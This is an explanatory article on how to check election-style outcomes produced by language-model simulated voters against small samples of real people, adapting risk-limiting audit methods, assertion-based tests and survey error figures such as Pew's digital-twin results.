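# Auditing simulated vote outcomes against small samples of real voters

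## Simulated votes, election audits and surveys that mix real and simulated answers

A simulated vote is the choice a language model produces when prompted to answer as a particular person, or type of person, would. A researcher can simulate a vote for every member of a population, add up the votes and announce a winner, but can't know whether the real population would have chosen the same winner without asking at least some of its members. Two established practices show how to check such a result with a small sample. In a risk-limiting audit, election officials check machine counts by reading a random sample of paper ballots. Survey researchers use a model to predict most of the answers and a smaller number of interviews to correct the predictions.

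### How a simulated vote comes about

To simulate a person's answer, a researcher prompts a language model with a profile, the question and the options, and instructs it to answer as that person. The profile may be a line of demographics (a 44-year-old woman in Ohio, no degree, leans Republican) or a long record of a real person's answers to earlier surveys. The model returns either a choice or a set of probabilities, such as 70 percent for one candidate and 30 percent for the other. To get probabilities, the researcher can ask the model for them directly, run the same prompt many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities the model computes for each possible next word.

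The way a researcher adds up individual predictions can change who wins a simulated vote. Suppose a model predicts that 60 people in a hundred each have a 55 percent chance of voting for candidate A, and the other 40 each have a 10 percent chance. If the researcher assigns each person their more likely choice, A wins by 60 to 40. If the researcher adds up the probabilities, A gets 37 votes and loses badly. The second count is the better forecast if the probabilities are accurate, but people use both methods, so anyone checking a simulated outcome has to know which one produced it.

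Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran the whole procedure in the spring of 2026, using three surveys that members of its national panel had already answered. It built a "digital twin" for each respondent, a simulated voter that stands for one identifiable person (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). There were 3,398 twins for one survey and 4,981 for another. For the largest survey, Pew cut the sample from 8,512 respondents to 6,700 because running the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost too much. Each twin's answers came from separate runs, so two twins with nearly the same profile could still disagree. Pew could then weight the twins as it weights real respondents, giving more influence to groups underrepresented in the panel. The totals still differed from the human ones by 12 points on average (Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate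 public opinion*, 2026).

Twins take the most resources to create, while personas invented by a chatbot take the least. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who spoke to Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, objected that models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. For most campaign research, Novelli preferred a middle option: a synthetic population that matches the real one in its mix of traits but copies no particular person, which avoids the legal and computing burdens of twins. That may be sensible for a campaign, but it limits what an auditor can check. The auditor can telephone the person a twin copies and compare the real vote with the simulated one, but a voter assembled from census proportions has no real counterpart, so the auditor can compare only totals.

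### What people want simulated votes for

Pollsters and campaigns already use simulated respondents. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reported that the news site Axios had cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses without at first labelling it as simulated. The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that questions AI personas instead of people. Aaru also advertises its technology as a tool for selecting candidates for office, and the British firm Prime Radiant is developing one that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI personas can mimic respondents in polls ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. Fintan Smith, who co-founded the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that simulated respondents could do for a routine market-research tracker but might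 fail on anything novel. Pollsters can check simulated election polls against the result.

When a simulation replaces a vote, there is no real result to check it against. A model that has learned how a member of a voting body tends to decide could vote for that member when they abstain or are absent. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes projects that represent individuals in roughly this way, by predicting their judgments on policy proposals. It also argues for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether. Evidence that the predictions are accurate would not fully answer that argument, because even if a model predicted a member's vote perfectly, the member would not have cast it.

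Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted to use simulation for far more decisions. *A proposal for importing society's values*, published in March 2023 on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, concerns the contested questions that constantly come up in chatbot conversations, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Technology companies mostly settle these questions by themselves. Leike wanted them answered by something like a mini-public, a small random group of citizens who study an issue, debate it and decide. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months, and there are millions of questions. Leike therefore proposed simulating mini-publics as a cheap approximation to democratic decisions, and explicitly not as a replacement for them.

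The proposal has four steps. First, developers collect contested questions. Second, they hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics and convictions, because people who share a demographic profile often disagree. Third, the developers train a model to reproduce what each participant contributed, given that person's background. Fourth, they run copies of the model with different backgrounds on a new question, have the copies debate, and combine the results into one answer. The copies might argue until they reach a compromise, or vote. Leike considered plain voting, ranked voting and quadratic voting, in which a person who cares a great deal can buy extra votes at a steeply rising price. Quadratic voting among real people invites a black market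 in votes, but the developers can prevent simulated people from trading. Leike pictured a button beside each ChatGPT reply with which a user could object. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, and a verdict against the reply could go to human reviewers.

Leike's blog post suggests several ways to check the simulation against real groups, but not enough to act on. The ordinary training score measures how well the model predicts the recorded text, so it rewards getting the phrasing right, which hardly matters here. Participants could instead rate how faithfully the model represents them, or the developers could convene real mini-publics and see whether the simulated ones reach the same decisions. Leike thought this last measure came closest to what matters, but it is also the most expensive because every comparison needs a real deliberation. Leike proposed continually testing some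 results against real people to keep the model accurate on new questions. These tests work well only when the backgrounds in the prompts belong to real people who can do the deliberating. Leike also suggested rerunning each debate with different participants to see whether the decision changes, and warned against relying too much on the simulation for important decisions.

The proposal does not specify how many real deliberations the check would need, or how large a mismatch should count as failure. These gaps matter more if the people running the simulation have a stake in the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* calls the idea fair, at least in theory, but raises the possibility that a company would handpick the jury to get the verdicts it wants. Comparing the simulated verdicts with those of a real group could expose this, provided the company does not also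 pick the real group.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Election officials face a similar problem with voting machines. A scanner can misread faint marks or be set up wrongly, and counting every ballot in every contest by hand takes a lot of labour. The remedy is a risk-limiting audit. The standard definition comes from Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023), he defines it as a procedure that never changes a correct outcome and that, when the reported outcome is wrong, has no more than a preset chance of failing to correct it. "Outcome" here means who or what won, so it can be right even if the reported totals are off by hundreds of votes.

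An audit runs as follows:

1. Voters mark paper ballots, or machines print them for voters to check, and officials guard the paper well enough that a full hand count of it would show who really won.
2. The machines count the votes, and officials report a winner.
3. Auditors draw ballots at random, by a method that nobody can predict or steer.
4. As they read the ballots, the auditors keep a running measure of the risk that the reported winner actually lost. Ballots that bear out the report push the measure down, and ballots that contradict it push the measure up.
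5. The auditors stop when the measured risk is at or below the limit. If it never gets there, they count every ballot by hand, and that count settles the outcome.

When the reported winner really won, an unlucky sample just creates extra work, because only a full count can change the winner, and the full count is assumed to be right. But if the reported winner really lost, an unlucky sample can push the measured risk down to the limit, and the auditors then stop and let the wrong result stand.

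The limit in step 5 is the risk limit. Virginia's election code, cited in the Virginia Department of Elections' *June 2023 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2023), defines it as the largest probability that the audit will fail to correct an outcome that differs from what a full hand count would find. With a 10 percent limit, if officials reported the wrong winner in a thousand elections and audited all of them, they could expect to miss at most a hundred of those errors. This does not mean that one in ten confirmed winners actually lost. Where machines seldom get the winner wrong, mistaken confirmations are much rarer than that.

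Virginia used the 10 percent limit in every such audit up to August 2023. One audit, in June 2023, covered a Democratic primary for the state's House of Delegates in Loudoun County. State election staff rolled ten-sided dice to get twenty digits, which became the starting number for the random draw, and the auditing software then picked ten precincts. Pairs of election officers signed for each batch of ballots and counted it by hand, while other people checked the batches in and out and observed. They went through 9,702 ballots, many of which did not include the contest. The officers handling absentee ballots sorted several thousand to find a few hundred that did. The audit found five valid votes that the scanners had recorded as blanks, four of them for the winner. The winner had led by more than 35 points, so these errors were far too few to cast doubt on the result, and the audit met its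 limit in the first round, after about three and a half hours.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Survey researchers usually want to estimate a share, such as the percentage of people who support a policy, and they have a different way to combine a model with a small sample. The model predicts an answer for everyone in the population, and the researchers interview some of those people and compare their real answers with the predictions. Say the model predicts 58 percent support in the whole population, but its predictions for the people interviewed average six points above their real answers. The researchers then correct 58 to 52. This works if the people interviewed are a random sample of the population, because the model's average error on them is then a fair estimate of its average error on everyone else. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) propose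 a standing survey panel that would interview some people, simulate others and use the human answers to correct the model's bias. So far they have tested only recruitment. Of the 1,201 people who completed their pilot in June 2026, 69 percent said they would be likely to join such a panel, compared with 83 percent for an ordinary one.

### The missing paper record

The Loudoun County audit depended on paper ballots in a court clerk's custody. Every vote was already recorded, so the officers did not have to find voters or persuade them to take part, and no voter could change their vote. A second pair of officers could have recounted the same batch from the same marks.

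A simulated vote has no box of paper ballots behind it. The file of model outputs records only what the model produced, so rechecking it can't show what the person would have chosen. The person's own vote doesn't exist until someone asks for it. By then the person may have heard new arguments or may not want to answer, and a different wording of the question might change the reply. Pew Research Center avoided this problem by simulating only people who had already filled in the survey. That is a good way to test a method, but everyone simulated still has to answer the survey.

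The lack of paper matters most at the last step of the audit, the full hand count. For a simulated vote, this would mean asking everybody, and the organisers ran the simulation to avoid doing that. A club with 300 members could do it if the sample failed to support the simulated winner, but nobody could do it for each of the millions of questions that Leike had in mind. Without a full count, an auditor cannot promise to correct a wrong outcome, which Stark's definition requires. The auditor can still promise to keep the chance of confirming a wrong outcome below the limit, but must leave the outcome unconfirmed if the sample does not provide enough evidence.

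## Turning the simulated outcome into statements a sample can test

Suppose organisers want to know whether a district's 200,000 registered voters would accept a proposal. A researcher simulates a vote for each of them and gets 110,000 for the proposal (55 percent) and 90,000 against. The organisers can afford to ask a few hundred of these people for a real answer, and they want to use the answers to decide whether they can announce that the proposal passes.

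"The proposal passes" is too vague to test. A sample can only test a definite claim, and the risk limit only holds if nobody adjusts the claim after seeing the answers. The organisers therefore write down eight things before they ask anyone:

1. The population: the 200,000 people on the electoral register on a stated day.
2. The exact question, including the order of the options and any explanation that goes with it.
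3. The date, or the few days, on which people will answer.
4. The voting rule: the proposal passes if more people vote for it than against it.
5. Who counts as voting. Here everyone on the register counts, and a person who would abstain adds to neither side.
6. The risk limit: 5 percent.
7. The simulated votes themselves, in a file that the organisers publish or time-stamp, along with the model, the prompts and the method of adding up.
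8. What they will do if the sample does not confirm the outcome.

### What goes wrong when an item stays open

An audit can work as designed and still confirm the wrong winner if it samples the wrong population. In *You can do RLAs for IRV*, Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) describe a San Francisco pilot that covered only the mail ballots in the 2019 race for district attorney. The pilot confirmed, with a measured risk of 0.3 percent, that Suzy Loftus had won those ballots, but Chesa Boudin won the election. The list of voters also has to be complete. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark (2020) calls an upper limit on the number of ballots crucial because, without one, any number of votes could be missing and any candidate could be the true winner.

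Turnout can reverse a result even if every simulated vote is right. If 60 percent of the supporters in the example and 80 percent of the opponents voted, the proposal would lose by 72,000 votes to 66,000. The organisers may claim that registered voters favour the proposal, or that it would win an ordinary referendum. For the second claim, they also have to simulate who turns out, and the real people in the sample have to represent those who would vote.

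The voting rule matters just as much when there are many options. In a vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects first, selected 7 projects. Equal shares, a rule that tries to give every group of voters its part of the budget, selected 17, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). Organisers who left the rule open could choose the one that gave the list of projects they preferred.

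The order of events in Colorado's election rules is a good model for auditing simulated votes. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), the state publishes the risk limit at least 32 days before election day. Ten days after the election, counties with suitable machines upload their file of vote records and its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll the dice that determine which ballots the auditors will read. By then, no county can correct only the records of those ballots. Organisers of a simulated vote can follow the same order, and may prefer to publish only the hash at first, which commits them to the file without showing people how a model predicts their neighbours will vote.

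The organisers should fix the settings as well, because a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that looks accurate. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known simulation of American survey respondents with 66 defensible combinations of model, prompt, randomness and background information. Among the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

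In a smaller test with 85 people, Cummins picked the combination of settings that came closest to the real answers of half of them. In that half, the simulated correlation between two attitudes was 0.169 and the real one was 0.165. In the other half, the simulated correlation was −0.02 and the real one was 0.357. The same procedure worked much better with 500 people. Still, the audit needs people whose answers nobody has looked at, because answers used to choose the settings can't also count as evidence.

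Time-stamping only the simulated votes leaves room for later choices about how to use them. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, simulated the 2024 US presidential election before election day and then blended the simulated votes with past results. The blend that best fitted the 2020 election gave past results a weight of about 0.90. They used 0.82, the lower end of the uncertainty range for that weight, and arrived at 310 Republican electoral votes. The actual number was 312. The simulation alone gave 319, and past results alone gave 291. They didn't preregister the study, and treating 310 as a forecast would require a time-stamp on the weight too.

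If the sample does not confirm the outcome, the organisers can ask more people, hold the real vote, or report no result. Asking more people, as Colorado does by drawing more ballots, requires a test that allows for repeated looks at the data. Holding the real vote is expensive but settles the matter whatever the model predicted. Reporting no result is cheap and honest, but the organisers need to have said beforehand what happens to the proposal in the meantime. Failure to confirm the simulated outcome does not refute it, because a sample can fail to confirm a true winner when the vote is close or the sample is small.

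The organisers should choose before they see the answers. Otherwise they will be tempted to change the prompt, simulate again and run another audit. If the proposal would really lose, each new audit has up to a 5 percent chance of passing it, and ten audits have up to a 40 percent chance of passing it at least once. The organisers can still safely call the real vote at any point. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about election auditors, who may stop sampling and count everything by hand whenever they like because this can't raise the risk.

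### Why the audit tries to reject "the outcome is wrong"

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and measures how surprising the data would be if that hypothesis were true. If the data would be surprising enough, the tester rejects the hypothesis. Otherwise the tester keeps it by default, which may mean that it is true or that there is too little data to tell.

Suppose the organisers ask 20 people, and 9 support the proposal and 11 oppose it. If their null hypothesis is that the simulation is right, they would expect 11 supporters. Nine or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in four, so they can't reject the hypothesis. They could then report that the real answers do not differ significantly from the simulated ones, even though most of the people they asked oppose the proposal. The hypothesis would be even harder to reject with a sample of five people, or two.

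An auditor therefore starts from the null hypothesis that the outcome is wrong. In the example, this means the proposal would get at most half of the valid votes, which includes a tie. Nine supporters out of 20 are no evidence against that, so the outcome stays unconfirmed. The organisers have to collect enough evidence to reject the hypothesis, which is harder with a small sample. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) states that, for any voting rule, rejecting the null hypothesis must guarantee that the real ballots produce the recorded winners.

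This choice also determines what the risk limit means. A test controls the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is "the outcome is wrong", rejecting it by mistake means confirming a wrong outcome, and the organisers can limit the chance of that to 5 percent by running the test at the 5 percent level.

### Winner, share or whole distribution

The organisers could claim that the simulation has the right winner, has the right share within some tolerance, or reproduces the whole distribution of answers. Election auditors test only the winner because, as Stark (2022) notes, nobody can expect to get the exact tallies right.

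A claim about the share needs a stated tolerance, say 3 points, so that the real share has to lie between 52 and 58 percent. The test for this is an equivalence test. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a common version, two one-sided tests, for comparing simulated with human results. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. In the example the organisers have to reject both "52 percent or less" and "58 percent or more". With p for the share of supporters in the sample and SE for its standard error, the typical size of its random error, they do so at the 5 percent level if

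(p − 0.52) / SE > 1.645 and (p − 0.58) / SE < −1.645.

This amounts to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval around p lies between 52 and 58 percent. With 400 people, the interval extends about 4.1 points to each side, so it is too wide to fit, whatever they answer. A sample of about 750 could pass, but only if its result was almost exactly 55 percent. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the organisers would need about 2,350 people, even if the simulation were exactly right. A single test of the winner would need about a quarter as many.

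Here, confirming the share also confirms the winner, because the proposal passes at every share from 52 to 58 percent. If the simulated share had been 51 percent, the same tolerance would run from 48 to 54 percent, and the organisers could confirm the share without knowing whether the proposal had passed.

With two options, the distribution is just the share. It becomes a separate claim when there are more options, or when the organisers want to predict how each group would vote. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and the model predicts 70 percent support among the young and 40 percent among the old. If the real figures were the other way round, total support would still be 55 percent. The simulation would have the right winner and the right share, but its prediction for each age group would be off by 30 points. To detect this, the organisers would need a large enough sample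 in each group.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found a similar divergence when they gave four language models the profiles of real respondents to a European survey about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors about individual people, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread and shape of the real answers. They conclude that researchers should check the property their intended use depends on. If the organisers only need to know whether the proposal passes, a claim about more than the winner would take many extra interviews to test and wouldn't help them.

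### Why "no significant difference" is not confirmation

Researchers who check simulated respondents often take the simulation as their null hypothesis. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested whether AI agents could replace people in experiments where respondents choose between profiles that differ in several features. One of its criteria accepted the simulated distribution if it did not differ significantly from the human one, meaning a test of the distance between them gave a p-value of at least 0.05. The researchers preregistered their thresholds so that no one could change them later, but this criterion still gets easier to meet as the number of human respondents falls.

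Suppose that in the example only 49 percent of the real voters support the proposal, so it would lose. The organisers ask a sample of voters and test whether their answers differ significantly from the simulated 55 percent. They will find no significant difference about a third of the time if they ask 400 people, and about three times in four if they ask 100, so a smaller sample makes the wrong outcome more likely to pass the test. If the null hypothesis is instead "the outcome is wrong", the chance of confirming a win for this losing proposal stays below 5 percent with either sample.

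Another criterion in the same work is also easier to meet with a smaller human sample. It required more than 70 percent of the simulated effects to fall inside the 95 percent intervals around the human estimates, and those intervals widen as the sample shrinks. A third criterion, an average error below 0.05, is better because a smaller sample makes it harder to meet. But the threshold is loose, since 0.05 is about as large as a typical effect in such experiments.

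An equivalence test distinguishes whether there is a difference from whether it is large enough to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used one to compare people's ratings of two AI models that adjust sound settings, with a tolerance of 0.25 on a five-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is within the tolerance, so the models count as equivalent, but it also just excludes zero, so there is probably a small difference between them.

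Agreement on direction is also weak evidence, because a model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers justify replacing participants with language models in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In the largest comparison they found, covering 156 experiments, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant among people.

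The opposite mistake is to blame the simulation for the randomness of the human sample. Suppose the simulation is perfect and exactly 55 percent of the real voters support the proposal. The standard error of the share among 400 random people is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 points. The average miss is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a perfect simulation would still appear to be off by 2 points on average, and by nearly 5 points or more about one time in twenty. To halve the average miss, the organisers would have to ask four times as many people. If they instead compared each person's answer with the vote simulated for that person, a perfect simulation would show no mismatches.

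Cummins measured this noise by splitting the 85 human participants into random halves a thousand times and comparing the correlation between the two attitudes in each half. The halves typically differed by 0.24, and simulated respondents missed the human correlation by 0.26. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because it mostly reflects how imprecise a correlation estimated from about 40 people is. In almost every split, at least one of the 252 combinations of settings that Cummins tried did better than the human half, and a researcher who was free to choose afterwards could have reported that one.

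### Writing the outcome as assertions

For a yes-or-no vote, the claim to test is that more people are for the proposal than against it. With more options or other voting rules, it's less obvious what to test. Stark's SHANGRLA method turns many kinds of outcome into assertions that the average of some score over all the ballots is greater than one half. The auditors choose the assertions so that if all of them are true, the reported winner must have won. For each assertion, the null hypothesis is that the average is one half or less.

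In the example, a vote for the proposal scores 1, a vote against scores 0, and an abstention or an invalid answer scores ½. If N is the number of people in the population, the average is

½ + (votes for − votes against) / 2N.

The average score is above one half exactly when more people vote for the proposal than against it, however many abstain. The simulated votes average 0.55. The auditor never learns the average for the real votes, but can score each sampled person and test whether it could be one half or less.

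The scores can't be negative, and they have an upper limit. Without these limits, a single unseen ballot could outweigh thousands of others, and only an enormous sample could rule that out.

For a plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins, the auditors write one assertion for each loser. Suppose the same 200,000 people choose between a library, a swimming pool and a park. In the simulation, 84,000 choose the library, 66,000 the pool and 40,000 the park, while 10,000 make no choice. The library wins if it beats the pool and also beats the park:

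| Vote | Score for "library beats pool" | Score for "library beats park" |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | 0 | ½ |
| Park | ½ | 0 |
| No choice | ½ | ½ |
| Average of the simulated votes | 0.545 | 0.61 |

The auditor doesn't need to test whether the pool beats the park, because the library wins either way. Suppose that of the first ten real people sampled, five choose the library, three choose the pool, one chooses the park and one makes no choice. Their scores average 0.6 for "library beats pool" and 0.7 for "library beats park". The auditor uses the same ten people to test both assertions, and keeps sampling until both tests succeed.

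Stark shows that an audit can test several assertions without making each test stricter. Statisticians usually need that correction because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If the pool would really beat the library, the auditor has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting "library beats pool". Confirming the library would require accepting both that assertion and the other one, which can't be more likely than accepting the false one alone. If there are several winners, the auditor compares each winner with each loser, so three winners and five losers make 15 assertions, each still tested at 5 percent.

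Approval voting, which lets people mark every option they find acceptable, uses the same scores. A ballot that approves the library but not the pool scores 1 for "library beats pool", the reverse scores 0, and a ballot that approves both or neither scores ½. Ballots can also be scored under rules that give points to each option, such as the Borda count, where options ranked higher get more points. If m is the most points an option can get from one ballot, the score is (points for the winner − points for the loser + m) / (2m).

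A two-thirds requirement needs different scores. A vote for the proposal scores ¾, a vote against scores 0, and an invalid vote scores ½. If exactly two-thirds of the valid votes are in favour, the average score is ½, and a larger share raises it. With 70 percent in favour, it is 0.525.

With only 55 percent in favour, the proposal in the example would fail under a two-thirds requirement. The assertion to test is then that more than a third of the valid votes are against. A vote against scores 1.5, a vote for scores 0, and an invalid vote again scores ½, so the simulated votes average 0.675. The outcome looks much safer than under a simple majority, because 55 percent is further from two-thirds than from one half.

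Blom, Budurushi and colleagues give a general recipe for such scores. It works whenever the auditors can write the claim as a sum of vote totals, each multiplied by a fixed number, that has to be greater than zero. For the two-thirds requirement, the claim is

votes for − ⅔ × all valid votes > 0.

Each ballot adds an amount g to this sum, where g is ⅓ for a vote in favor, −⅔ for a vote against and 0 for an invalid vote. The ballot's score is (g − a) / (−2a), where a is the lowest possible value of g, here −⅔. This gives scores of ¾, 0 and ½, as before. The same method covers the claim that the real share lies within 3 points of the simulated one, which becomes two assertions, that more than 52 percent of the valid votes are for the proposal and that more than 42 percent are against it.

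### Ranked ballots

In instant-runoff voting, people rank the options. The counters eliminate the option with the fewest first choices, pass each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeat until one option is left. First choices alone therefore don't determine the winner. In the library example, the park is eliminated first. If 32,000 of its 40,000 supporters rank the pool second and 8,000 rank the library second, the pool wins by 98,000 to 92,000, even though it trailed the library by 18,000 first choices. The model therefore has to simulate a full ranking for every voter, and the auditor has to ask real people for their full rankings.

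The auditor could check every step of the count, but this would often mean testing close comparisons that make no difference to the winner. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, developed the first practical method that avoids this. The idea is to rule out every order of elimination that ends with a different winner. With three options there are six orders, and four of them end with the library or the park winning. Three assertions exclude all four:

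- The pool has more first choices than the park, so the pool can't go out first.
- The library has more first choices than the park, so the library can't go out first.
- Once the park is out, more ballots prefer the pool to the library than the reverse.

Their simulated averages are 0.565, 0.61 and 0.515, so the comparison between the pool and the library would need most of the sampling. When there are more candidates, a stronger kind of assertion can exclude many orders at once. If candidate A has more first choices than there are ballots that either rank B above A or rank B and omit A, then B can never overtake A.

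San Francisco's pilot audit used such assertions. Four candidates can be eliminated in 24 different orders, and someone other than Loftus wins in 18 of them. Eleven assertions were enough to exclude all 18, and Blom and colleagues confirmed them with 200 ballots. The auditors compared each sampled paper ballot with the ranking the scanner had recorded for it. The check took less than an hour, not counting the time spent fetching the ballots.

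The software picks the assertions that would be easiest to confirm if the recorded rankings were accurate, but simulated rankings may be far less accurate than a scanner's records. If all the assertions are true, the reported winner is right, but the winner can also be right when some of them are false. Suppose that in reality the park has more first choices than the library, and the pool still wins. The assertion about the library and the park is then false, and the audit would probably fail to confirm a correct outcome. The risk limit still holds, because true assertions guarantee the winner however the auditors chose them, but the organisers might hold a real vote unnecessarily.

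*Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no recorded rankings, and *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) explains how it works. For each order of elimination that ends with a different winner, the auditors list the comparisons that would have to be true for that order to occur. As the sampled ballots come in, they give more weight to the comparisons that look most clearly false, and they stop when they have strong evidence against every such order. This method seems the better choice when organisers don't trust the simulated rankings. When accurate records exist, auditors can use them to reduce the number of ballots they need to sample.

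### Several seats and shared budgets

The single transferable vote uses rankings to fill several seats. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and the surplus passes to the next choices at a reduced value. In *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2024) give an example with 21,001 ballots and a quota of 7,001. The first winner has 9,001 votes, a surplus of 2,000, so each of those ballots passes on at a value of 2,000/9,001, or about 0.22. That value depends on everyone else's ballots, so auditors can't score a ballot by looking at it alone. Instead, they also test an upper and a lower limit for the value, and check that the second winner would win at any value between them. In some contests this is not enough, and they can confirm only that certain candidates won or lost.

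Small differences in the counting rule can also change who wins. In another of their examples, the second seat goes to a different candidate if the counters first drop everyone who has no chance of winning. Audit methods for contests with three or more seats are recent, and *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) lists several from 2025 and 2026.

Elections that give parties seats in proportion to their votes are easier to write as assertions, but a few votes can decide some of the seats. Blom, Budurushi and colleagues estimated how many ballots an audit would need to check in 21 local elections in the German state of Hesse. Each party there first gets the whole number of seats its vote share entitles it to, and the leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders. At a 5 percent risk limit, checking only the whole-number seats would take between 8 and 1,180 ballots. Checking every party's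 seat total would take at least 933 ballots, and more than 86,000 in one district. In Limburg-Weilburg it would take a full recount, because the last seat depended on a gap of 62 votes and a single ballot could carry up to 71. These estimates assume that the records contain no errors, which would be an unreasonable assumption for simulated votes.

The organisers can make the task easier by claiming less. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, test only whether a party won enough seats to form a government. An error in one seat doesn't matter as long as the party won enough of the others, and the auditors can stop sampling ballots from seats that the party seems to have lost.

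In participatory budgeting, residents decide which projects a city should fund. Some cities use knapsack ballots, in which each person picks a set of projects that fits the budget. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method. The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of projects, and 20 projects can form more than a million sets. As *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes, a voter's favourite set is only one of these, so the ballot doesn't show how the voter would compare the others.

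When the city funds projects in order of popularity, a short list of assertions may still be enough to confirm the result. Say the budget is 10 million euros, and the library costs 6 million, the pool 5 million and the park 4 million. The city funds the park wherever it ranks, along with whichever of the library and the pool gets more votes, so the single assertion "library beats pool" confirms the whole result. With 20 projects of different costs, far more comparisons can matter, and some will probably be close.

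Equal shares is even harder to turn into statements a sample can test. This rule divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. How much they have left depends on which projects they have already paid for, which depends on how everyone else voted. As with the transferable vote, a ballot has no fixed score. Blom, Budurushi and colleagues know of no general way to find assertions that guarantee an outcome, and suspect that none exists. Organisers who simulate such a vote could audit a simpler claim, such as that most residents approve of the library, and leave the rest of the budget unconfirmed.

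## How far simulated votes have been from real ones

To choose a sample size before seeing any real votes, the organisers have to guess roughly how far the simulated vote share may be from the real one, so that they can estimate the lead among real voters. They may also need to guess the individual error rate, which is the share of people whose simulated vote differs from their real vote. If the auditor compares each sampled person's vote with the one simulated for them, a higher error rate means a larger sample. Bad guesses don't affect the risk limit, but the organisers may pay for interviews they don't need or run out of money before they can confirm a true outcome.

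The individual error rate and the error in the simulated vote share can be very different, because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose a simulation of 200,000 voters predicts 110,000 votes for a proposal and 90,000 against, but 30,000 of the predicted supporters would really vote against it and 20,000 of the predicted opponents would really vote for it. The simulation has 50,000 votes wrong, an individual error rate of 25 percent. The real vote would be a tie at 100,000 each, so the simulated share is only 5 points too high, but that is enough to pass a proposal that should have failed.

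### Errors in the totals

Pew Research Center gave its digital twins far richer profiles than most organisers could. The model received each person's demographics, party, votes in 2022 and 2024, and answers to 71 questions from an earlier survey. Pew also had a second model, in the role of a social scientist, write a short note on what each person's profile implied. For the March and April surveys, Pew started running the twins as soon as the real survey closed, so public opinion had little time to change.

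The results were still poor. The error averaged 12 points across nearly 300 questions and exceeded 15 points on about 28 percent of them, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). The twins simulated the same people who had answered the survey, so an unlucky sample can't explain the gap. The average error was 11.3 points in the January survey, 14.7 in March and 11.2 in April. The March survey included factual questions, which the twins answered correctly far more often than real adults did. For example, 98 percent of the twins correctly identified the right guaranteed by the First Amendment, compared with 52 percent of real adults. The January and April figures are probably the better guide for a vote, although many of those questions had more than two answers.

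The simulation put approval of President Trump at 46 percent in both January and April, while approval among real adults fell from 37 percent to 34 percent. Pew Research Center had last measured approval as high as 46 percent in early 2025. The twins of Democrats were within 3 points of the real Democrats, so nearly all the error came from Republicans, 88 percent of whom approved in the simulation and 69 percent in the April survey. The model seems to have missed a fall in approval among Republicans. An audit of the claim that fewer than half of adults approve would still have found it correct, because the simulated and real figures were both below 50 percent.

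A large error in the share doesn't always mean the wrong winner. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 percent of the twins thought China gains more than the United States from trade between them. Only 42 percent of real adults did, but this was their most common answer. However, an error of only 10 points created a false majority on the war with Iran, where 51 percent of the twins thought the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties, compared with 41 percent of real adults.

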